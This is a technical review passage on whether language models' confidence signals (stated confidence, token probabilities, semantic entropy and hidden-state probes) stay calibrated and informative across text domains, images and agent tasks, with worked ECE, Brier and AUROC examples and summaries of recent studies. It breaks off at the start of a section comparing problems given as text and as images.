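# Do Language Models' Confidence Signals Carry Over from Text Questions to Images, Tools and Agent Tasks?

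## What is a confidence signal, and how is it tested?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then a sampling routine picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. A confidence signal is any number taken from the model or its behaviour to estimate the chance that its output is correct. A system can use that number to decide whether to show an answer, look something up, try again or pass the question to a person.

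Researchers developed and tested these signals mostly on models that read and write only text, using questions with known answers. Models now also read images, click through web pages and run code, and researchers don't yet know how much of the earlier work applies to these tasks.

### From tokens to trajectories

If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product, with each token conditional on everything before it:

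$$p(y\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\times p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\cdots\times p(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Developers train a base model to predict the next token across a large body of text. Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on example requests and replies, and often on human judgements of which reply is better (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The tuned model answers the user's question and will state its confidence when asked.

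The same tuning makes the model's probabilities match its accuracy less closely. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on multiple-choice exam questions. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.06 to 0.19. The gap reached 0.22 when the researchers added the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. A good result for a base model is therefore weak evidence that the tuned version, which people use, will do as well.

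An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a mouse click. A surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The full record of one run is called a trajectory. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $(s_0,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_T,o_T)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state and each action $a_t$ is followed by an observation $o_t$. An agent's confidence score may refer to a single action or to the success of the whole run, whereas a trivia question has only one answer to be confident about. Part of the uncertainty also comes from tools and websites that the model does not control.

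### Four kinds of signal

Verbalised confidence is a probability or score that the model writes because the prompt asks for one. For example, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) asked for a guess and the probability that it was right in a single reply. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) asked each model for its confidence before it answered (pre-solution confidence) and again afterwards (post-solution confidence). Either way, stating the number takes only a few tokens and works through any chat interface. Kale could therefore include closed models such as GPT-5.4 for this signal, but not for any other.

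The drawback is that the stated number is itself generated text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that it depends both on whether the model contains information about its own uncertainty and on whether its words express that information accurately. The number also depends on how the answer is presented. The tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested rated the same answer about 18 percentage points higher, on average, when it appeared in the model's own turn than in the user's.

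Token-probability confidence is computed with the formula above. Because a product shrinks as the answer gets longer, researchers often use the geometric mean, $p(y\mid x)^{1/T}$. The model has already computed these probabilities, so the signal needs almost no extra computation, but the developer has to release them. They are always available for open-weight models, while access to closed models varies. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that blocks access to log-probabilities for reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. Another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that they were available with the reasoning effort set to none.

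The score also depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four datasets and measured their token probabilities twice, once after a bare question and once after the prompt that had produced the answer. The average AUROC (a measure of ranking, defined below, where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Verbalised confidence scored 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change of context reversed whether token probabilities or verbalised confidence ranked the answers better.

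Sampling consistency needs several answers to the same input. For short answers one can count how many samples agree with the most common one. Sentences need more care, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as strings and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested across a range of models and tasks, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. The researchers sample ten answers and put two in the same cluster if each entails the other. In the simplest version, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out, the probability $p(C_k)$ of a cluster is the share of samples that fall in it, and

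$$H=-\sum_{k}p(C_k)\log p(C_k)$$

If all ten samples share one meaning, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, a split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30. High entropy means low confidence. Entropy can rank answers directly, but it isn't a probability, so it must be converted to one before its calibration can be checked.

Farquhar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that treated every wording as different. Semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes consistently, because it is zero when all ten samples contain the same misconception. It is also harder to apply to actions, where similar wording doesn't establish whether two outputs are equivalent. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result,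 while identical tool calls can return different results after the environment has changed.

A hidden-state probe uses the model's internal activations. At each layer the model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, $\mathbf h$. A researcher runs the model on many questions, marks its answers right or wrong, saves a vector for each and fits a small classifier. The usual form is logistic regression:

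$$p(\text{correct}\mid\mathbf h)=\sigma(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h+b)$$

Here $\mathbf w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Studies differ in which vector they use. Kale uses the one at the last token of the prompt that asks for a confidence, whereas Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, use the one at the first token of the answer and a different classifier, a random forest. A trained probe adds almost no computation when the model runs, but it needs labelled examples for training and access to the activations, which is rarely available for closed models.

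| Signal | Takes in | Gives out | Extra cost per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | A prompt asking for a number | A stated probability or score | A few tokens | Text output |
| Token-probability confidence | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | A score from 0 to 1 | None | Token probabilities |
| Sampling consistency | Several answers to one input | A share in agreement, or an entropy | One generation per extra sample | Text output, repeated sampling |
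| Hidden-state probe | An activation vector | A predicted probability of success | Almost none, after training on labelled examples | Internal activations |

### Calibration and discrimination

To test a confidence signal, we record two values for each output, the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A signal is calibrated if, at every confidence level, the share of correct outputs matches the confidence, so that 80% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks correct outputs above wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values.

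Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts $N$ outputs into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by bin size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The result depends on how the researcher draws the bins, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable. The Brier score avoids bins by taking the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

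$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

For both measures lower is better. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a random success $c^+$ has a higher score than a random failure $c^-$, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c^+>c^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(c^+=c^-)$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 for five and gets four right, and it states 0.6 for the other five and gets two right. Accuracy in the two groups is 0.8 and 0.4, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 in the first group and 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 in the second. The total is 2.25, which divided by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225.

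The AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24, or about 0.71.

Now suppose the model had stated 0.6 every time. Six of the ten answers were right, so this forecast is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But it is useless for deciding which answers to check, because every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Real models can also state nearly the same confidence every time, without being calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked simply for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

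The original forecast has the opposite fault, which is easier to fix: its ranking of the answers is informative, but its probabilities are too high. Dividing the odds by 2.25 turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.4, matching the observed accuracies. This doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same.

| Forecast for the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
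| 0.9 and 0.6, as stated | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.4, after rescaling | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The uninformative forecast has the worst Brier score because the score rewards both calibration and separating good answers from bad. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for that separation, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. For the forecast as stated, this is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225.

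Temperature scaling is the best-known repair of this kind. It raises each probability to a power $\beta$ and rescales the results to add up to one, with $\beta$ chosen on examples whose outcomes are known. A $\beta$ below 1 makes overconfident probabilities less extreme. When each answer has a single probability of being right, this keeps the answers in the same order. It could not fully repair the example above, which also needs a shift, because no temperature moves 0.6 below 0.5.

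Two confidence signals can rank outputs equally well but differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the stated confidence of a model that forecasts events. Both have an AUROC of about 0.76, but the ECE is 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts that the model put at 0.93 came true only 70% of the time. Either signal could be used to pick the least certain tenth of the outputs for rechecking, but weighing the harm of a failure against the effort of asking a person requires accurate probabilities.

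An AUROC also depends on which outputs are compared. When the outputs answer many different questions, a score can reach a high AUROC just by separating hard questions from easy ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore also compares answers to the same question.

### Early work, and what "carrying over" could mean

Much of the current approach goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "True". They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. In a side experiment, an RLHF-trained model looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature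 setting of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests.

A year later, Tian and colleagues asked popular RLHF-trained chat models to state their confidence. Many of the models' interfaces did not provide token probabilities. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for probabilities estimated from the agreement of ten samples. On questions built around common misconceptions, the stated probabilities were still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.389. Developers have not made such tests routine. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models and found no calibration figures.

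In the strongest sense, a confidence signal carries over to a new setting if the same trained estimator works there unchanged. A probe must keep the same weights, and verbalised confidence must keep the same prompt and cut-off. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with a predictor of correct answers trained only on trivia. On arithmetic, it had an excellent AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194, because its probabilities were off. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction task, its AUROC was only 0.606. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on hidden states did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset.

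In a weaker sense, a confidence signal carries over if the method that produces it works again after retraining on examples from the new setting. When Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic, LAMBADA and coding problems to the training data, the Brier score on arithmetic fell to 0.042 and the AUROC on LAMBADA rose to 0.853. This retraining requires a label for every new example. Labeling a trivia example takes one short answer and a comparison with the answer key, while labeling an agent task may take a complete run and a check of what the run achieved.

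Only the general finding may also carry over. For images as well as text, activations might contain more information about errors than the model's stated confidence score does, even if the useful layer, the classifier and the prompt all have to change. A developer would then know what to try, but little about how well it would work.

The strongest version of the claim that confidence signals carry over to agent tasks is largely untested. Lin and colleagues searched 120 papers and found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict which of an agent's actions will be correct during a long task with tools.

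## What has been found on factual, logical and mathematical questions?

Kale compared models' confidence before and after answering, using the same tests on factual, logical and mathematical questions. Kale wanted to know whether a model's confidence becomes more accurate after it writes an answer, and how much of that improvement a predictor can recover from activations saved before it answers. An early estimate is useful because a system can then pass a question to a search engine or a larger model without generating an answer first.

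### How the experiment worked

Kale tested seven instruction-tuned models on nine public datasets. The factual questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, the logical ones from RiddleBench, StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, and the mathematical ones from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), SVAMP and MATH (competition problems). Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were closed and supplied only verbalised confidence. The other five were open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

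The model received three prompts for each question. The first told it to consider, without solving the problem, how many steps the problem would take and how it might go wrong, and then to output only a percentage. The second posed the problem again and asked for an answer. The third asked for the probability that this answer was correct.

For the open models, Kale saved the activations for both confidence prompts at every eighth layer. Kale then compressed each vector to 128 dimensions, trained a logistic regression for each layer to predict whether the answer was correct, and kept the layer with the lowest ECE on validation questions. Kale used 1,800 questions from each dataset, 60% for training and 40% for testing, and averaged the results over three random splits.

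### Stated confidence and probes

Verbalised confidence was usually slightly better when models gave it after answering than before. Across 21 comparisons (seven models in three domains), ECE fell in 19 and AUROC rose in 20, but most of the changes were a few hundredths, about as large as the variation between random splits. The biggest change was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.50, no better than chance at predicting which problems it would get right, to 0.79. On logic, the same model's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

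The probes did better than the stated numbers in all three domains. These are averages over the five open models:

| Domain | Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Verbalised | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Facts | Probe | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Logic | Verbalised | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Logic | Probe | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
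| Mathematics | Verbalised | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Mathematics | Probe | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

After the answer, the probes' ECE was lower than that of stated confidence by 0.17 on facts, 0.20 on logic and only 0.06 on mathematics. These gaps probably overstate how much more information the activations contain, because Kale fitted the probes to labelled answers from the same dataset but didn't correct the stated numbers. AUROC is a fairer comparison because rescaling can't improve it, and the probes' AUROC was higher by 0.09, 0.13 and 0.05, respectively. The comparison doesn't cover closed models. On facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07 before answering and 0.08 after, lower than the probes' average on the open models.

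Calibration was usually best in the middle of the network, around layers 16 to 24, and often worse near the end. For Llama-3.1-8B on facts, the post-solution probe had an ECE of 0.14, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.18 at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32. The best-calibrated layer was not always the best at ranking answers. For Qwen3-14B on logic, layer 32 had the highest AUROC, 0.80, but also the worst ECE, 0.24. A developer who only wants to pick out the riskiest answers might therefore choose a different layer from the one Kale's rule selects.

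Whether a probe reveals more than the model's output also depends on the questions and on how the output is read. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared an activation-based classifier with the probability that Qwen2-7B gave to "True" when it was shown an answer. The two were about equal on questions about science, common sense and fact-checking, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 for the classifier and 0.93 to 0.95 for the probability. The classifier was clearly better only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where it scored 0.93 and the probability scored 0.48. The answers in these tests came from the datasets, so the result may not hold for answers a model writes itself.

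On mathematics, a classifier that uses only the text of a model's reasoning can do almost as well as a probe of its hidden states. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe on the reasoning that two Qwen3 models wrote for hard problems, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger.

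Kale also tried small neural networks as probes. Their ECE was 0.33 or higher in every domain, far worse than logistic regression, which Kale took to suggest that the information is mostly linear. But each probe had only 600 training examples, so overfitting alone could explain the gap. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used at least 643,000 training pairs per layer and found that a small neural network beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on trivia. Kale's preference for linear probes is sensible when labels are scarce, but Kale's results don't settle how models represent correctness.

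### Future confidence distillation

The post-solution probe is the best of Kale's estimators, but it needs a finished answer and a second prompt, which together cost 2.2 to 2.5 times as much as a pre-solution estimate. Future confidence distillation tries to get some of the same benefit at the lower price. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the training questions, mark its answers, and save the activations from before and after each answer, $\mathbf h_i^{\text{pre}}$ and $\mathbf h_i^{\text{post}}$.
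2. Train a post-solution probe on the correctness labels. Its output for each question, $t_i$, is the teacher score, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Fit a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the teacher score from the pre-solution activations at the same layer:

$$\min_{\mathbf w,b}\ \sum_i\bigl(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h_i^{\text{pre}}+b-t_i\bigr)^2+\alpha\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2$$

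4. For a new question, run only the pre-solution prompt and apply the regression.

It may seem odd that copying a teacher's estimate could work better than training on the true labels. The advantage is that a label is all or nothing. A lucky guess counts as 1, just like an answer the model knows well, whereas the teacher might score the guess at 0.55. Suppose the teacher's score were the true probability of success given the post-solution activations, and that those activations kept everything the earlier ones contained. Then the two targets would have the same average for any pre-solution state:

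$$\mathbb E[\,y\mid\mathbf h^{\text{pre}}]=\mathbb E\bigl[\,\mathbb E[\,y\mid\mathbf h^{\text{post}}]\,\bigm|\,\mathbf h^{\text{pre}}\bigr]$$

The regression would learn the same quantity from less noisy examples. Distillation can therefore help find information that the early activations already contain, but it can't supply information that the model computes only while solving the problem.

The results, again averaged over the five open models, fit this account:

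| Domain | Pre-solution probe | Distilled | Post-solution probe | Gap recovered, as Kale reports it | Gap recovered, from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 | 66% | 58% |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 | 59% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 32% | 53% |

The first three columns of figures are AUROCs. Kale's percentages don't match the ones calculated from these columns, perhaps because Kale calculated a percentage for each model and then averaged them. Mathematics has the smallest share by either method, and also the smallest absolute gain, 0.018.

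Kale describes the method as sample-efficient. With 25 training examples, the distilled predictor for Llama-3.1-8B had an average ECE of 0.276, compared with 0.337 for a pre-solution probe trained on 25 labels, and the gains levelled off at 300 to 400 examples. However, the teacher had learned from the full training set, so the result doesn't show that 25 labelled answers are enough.

Training on a probe's scores can also improve the confidence a model states. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, sampled reasoning and answers from Qwen3-14B, replaced its stated confidence with a probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the result. On three factual datasets not used in training, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. When they instead used the share of correct answers among 20 samples as the training target,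 ECE fell only to 0.228, even though a share based on ten samples estimates the model's accuracy better than the probe does. Xi and colleagues suggest that a student model can learn the part of the target that the model's activations encode and can only memorise the rest, which their evidence supports but doesn't prove.

Kale's set-up limits how far the results generalize. Kale ran the open models with 4-bit weights, a compressed format that may change their activations. Kale also rebalanced the datasets, and because calibration depends on the mix of questions, the ECE may differ on the questions users actually ask. The AUROCs are modest too. An AUROC of 0.731 means that a random wrong answer scores above a random right one more than a quarter of the time, and at 0.652 this happens more than a third of the time.

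Kale collected one answer per question, with no randomness in the sampling, so a predictor could do well just by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests this on synthetic logic problems. Across 1,164 questions, a probe on the model's activations predicted success about as well as token probabilities combined with simple features of the question. But when the probe compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was detecting more than question difficulty. On trivia, Xi and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.64 among answers to the same question.

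### Transfer to other datasets and domains

Transfer between kinds of text question is the easiest test of a confidence signal, because the model, the input format and the meaning of "correct" stay much the same. If a signal works on trivia but not on arithmetic, there is little reason to expect it to work on screenshots or web searches.

Kale's distilled predictors carried over partly to a new dataset in the same domain, but failed across domains. With 500 training examples, their average ECE was 0.19 on new questions from the training dataset and 0.27 on a different dataset from the same domain, where pre-solution probes trained directly on labels had 0.31. Across domains, ECE was between 0.55 and 0.63 for both methods at every training size, and distillation had the lower error at only three of the seven sizes. Both were worse calibrated than always answering "50%", which can't give an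 ECE above 0.5. Kale reports only ECE for the cross-domain tests, so it is unclear whether the predictors could still rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

Other researchers have measured ranking, and their results differ widely, partly because their probes were trained on different data. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on three other datasets, where most of the probes scored close to chance. When they trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out, probes on instruction-tuned models scored 0.73 to 0.91. Kale's results may also have benefited from training on more than one dataset. The main text describes training on one dataset and testing on another, but according to an appendix, the training examples came from two datasets and the test questions from the third.

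Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA alone that transferred to other datasets. They suspected that ordinary probes rely on shortcuts, such as answer length, that happen to correlate with correctness in one dataset. To block these shortcuts, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the word was right. They balanced the four combinations of correct or incorrect answer and "True" or "False", so the label couldn't be predicted from the answer alone. On Gemma-2-2b, an ordinary probe scored slightly higher than the new kind on TriviaQA (0.769 against 0.759) but much lower on HaluEval, another set of factual questions (0.654 against 0.745). The new probes did better in five of six such transfers, although the two kinds also read activations at different tokens, which may account for some of the difference.

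The evidence on transfer from factual questions to mathematics is mixed. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations taken at the end of a trivia question, before the model had written anything. The probes transferred to questions about cities and birth years, and even to simple sums, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, but were at or near chance on GSM8K's word problems. Xi and colleagues, by contrast, found that a trivia-trained probe ranked Qwen3-14B's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with an AUROC of 0.864. They took the activations after the model had finished reasoning, when more information is available, but the models and problems also differ, so timing may not fully explain the better result. In another partial success, *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that probes trained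 on multiple-choice questions with artificially induced uncertainty also improved calibration on 500 MATH problems.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers and asked whether each was correct. They trained probes to predict the model's verdict from activations at the line break just after the answer, one on answers to TriviaQA and the other on answers to MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The MNLI probe worked well on trivia, but the trivia probe was not far above chance on MNLI. The researchers suggest that the MNLI probe found a general sign of error, while the trivia probe found one specific to trivia. Both probes predict the model's verdict rather than whether the answer is right, and Gemma judged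 68% of its wrong trivia answers correct.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, covered the widest range of tasks, with 25. They copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where it had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict whether the copied state would produce the right answer. In 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, a probe trained on one task performed above chance on the other. Transfer was better between tasks of the same type, with average AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.67 for the two models. Transfer involving arithmetic was among the weakest.

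| Study | Training task | Test task | What the probe predicts | AUROC on training task | AUROC on test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | TriviaQA | EntityQuestions (facts) | Correctness | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Xi and colleagues | TriviaQA | MATH-500 | Correctness | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | TriviaQA | PopQA (facts) | Whether "True" or "False" fits the answer | 0.69–0.76 | 0.57–0.68 |
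| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Correctness, before answering | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.60 |
| Cho and colleagues | TruthfulQA | Three other datasets | Correctness of supplied answers | 0.73–0.97 | 0.39–0.66 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | MNLI | TriviaQA | The model's verdict on its answer | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | TriviaQA | MNLI | The model's verdict on its answer | 0.99 | 0.59 |
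| Mehrafarin and Konstas | A reasoning task | A different type of reasoning task | Whether a copied state gives the right answer | 0.84, 0.80 | 0.65, 0.62 |

### Why ranking can survive when calibration does not

On MATH-500, the probe that Xi and colleagues trained on trivia questions was good at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, as measured by AUROC, but it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.398. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar combination of good discrimination and poor calibration on arithmetic.

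The formula for a linear probe, $\sigma(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h+b)$, shows how this can happen. If every activation vector in the new domain differs from its counterpart in the old one by the same vector $\boldsymbol\delta$, then $\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h$ changes by $\mathbf w^{\top}\boldsymbol\delta$ for every answer. This makes all the probabilities wrong but leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

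Ranking fails for a different reason. Let $\mathbf d$ be the average difference between the activations of right and wrong answers in the new domain. The probe separates the two groups by $\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf d$ on average. If this is still positive, some of the ranking usually survives. If it is near zero, the probe ranks no better than chance, and if it is negative, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. Cho and colleagues found the negative case when they moved probes from TruthfulQA to HaluEval and got AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the information, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the first probe's. Bhandari and colleagues got better results on HaluEval, but they left out the passages that come with its questions and let the models write their own answers, so a change of format may matter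 as much as a change of subject.

Calibration can stay good when accuracy changes. Qwen3-14B answered 73% of questions correctly on TriviaQA and only 27% on EntityQuestions, but the probe's ECE was almost the same, at 0.015 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on EntityQuestions. EntityQuestions had more questions the model was unlikely to answer correctly, and a score of 0.3 still meant about a 30% chance that the answer was right.

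On MATH-500, the same score corresponded to a different chance that the answer was correct. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the model's higher accuracy there, 94%, but that can't fully explain it. With so few wrong answers, nearly all of the ECE must come from scores that were too low, so the average score was at most about 0.66, compared with about 0.73 on TriviaQA. Scores fell while accuracy rose, so the activations must have shifted too.

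The model's stated confidence shows the opposite pattern on the same answers, with a low ECE (0.045) but an AUROC of only 0.638. The ECE is low only because nearly all the answers are right. The probe is much better at identifying the wrong answers.

If a probe still tends to rank correct answers above incorrect ones in the new domain, rescaling on a modest number of labelled examples from that domain can fix its probabilities. Otherwise, the probe needs retraining. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that training on two datasets together improved predictions across them, but that a separate correction for each could still improve calibration.

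### What Kale did not test

Kale claims transfer only between datasets within one domain, and notes that the experiments did not cover images or other non-text input, planning over many steps, tool use, or agents that interact with users or an environment. Kale also names larger reasoning models as a next step. Other researchers have since made their own before-and-after comparisons for agents and trained their own probes on agent runs.

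## Do the signals still work when the question includes an image?

A developer can get a text-only language model to answer questions about an image in two ways. One is to have another program turn the image into text, by describing it (captioning) or copying out its words and numbers, and pass that text to the model. The other is to build the model into a vision-language model, which takes in the image itself. Both add a source of error that confidence signals developed on text questions may miss.

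### How a misread image gets past a text model

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in 2024 and 50 in 2025, and a user asks by what percentage sales grew. The right answer is 25%. A captioning program misreads the 2025 bar as 60 and passes "40 in 2024, 60 in 2025" to the language model. The model correctly calculates growth of 50% from those figures and states a confidence of 95%.

That confidence is reasonable, because 50% is the right answer to the question the model received. The other signals fail in the same way. The token probabilities are high. All ten samples give 50%, so the semantic entropy is zero. A probe reads activations from a sound calculation.

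If $R$ means that the program read the image correctly and $A$ that the final answer is right, then

$$p(A)=p(R)\,p(A\mid R)+p(\lnot R)\,p(A\mid \lnot R)$$

The text model's confidence at best estimates $p(A\mid R)$, the probability that the answer is correct given that the image was read correctly. If the captioning program misreads 20 charts out of 100, all 20 lead to wrong answers, and the model makes a reasoning error on 4 of the other 80, accuracy is 76%, while confidence averages about 95%. A signal that ranked all four reasoning errors below every success, but scored the misread charts no differently from the successes, would have an AUROC of (4 + 20 × 0.5)/24, or about 0.58.

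If a caption describes the image wrongly, sampling more answers from it only repeats the error. A developer would need to sample several captions, or combine the text model's confidence with a separate estimate of whether the caption is right.

A vision-language model could in principle do better. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. An image encoder produces a vector for each small patch of the image, a projector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for its tokens, and the language model processes them together with the question. Its token probabilities and activations can therefore reflect a blurred label or a half-hidden object.

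A vision-language model can answer a question about an image without using the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes earlier work in which such models gave confident and often correct answers when no image was supplied.

### What current models still misread

The best models now read most simple images correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with an image. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. These rates probably understate accuracy in ordinary use, because the exam includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong.

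Most of the remaining errors came from images. On a stricter measure, which requires four correct tries on all four variants, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only groups and 64% to 89% on groups with images. About 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception errors. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed in 84% of cases. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial tasks, also found more perception errors than reasoning errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people.

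More reasoning did little to correct misread images. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. On text, confidence is usually better when measured after the answer than before it. That advantage may be smaller for images if the model misreads the image at the start and its reasoning never corrects the error.

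Repeated sampling would catch only some of these failures. On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model failed on all six tries. If the model gave the same wrong answer each time, its confidence score based on sampling consistency would be the highest possible.

Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But the researchers didn't label right answers for hedging, so it is unclear whether hedging is a sign of error or just a habit of style.

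### The same problem as text and as an image

The cleanest way to test whether an image affects confidence is to present the same problem as text and as an image. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* using IsoBench, a set of problems in mathematics, games, science and algorithms. For example, a mathematical function appears as either a graph or an equation. They asked each model to reason step by step, answer, and state its confidence as a percentage.

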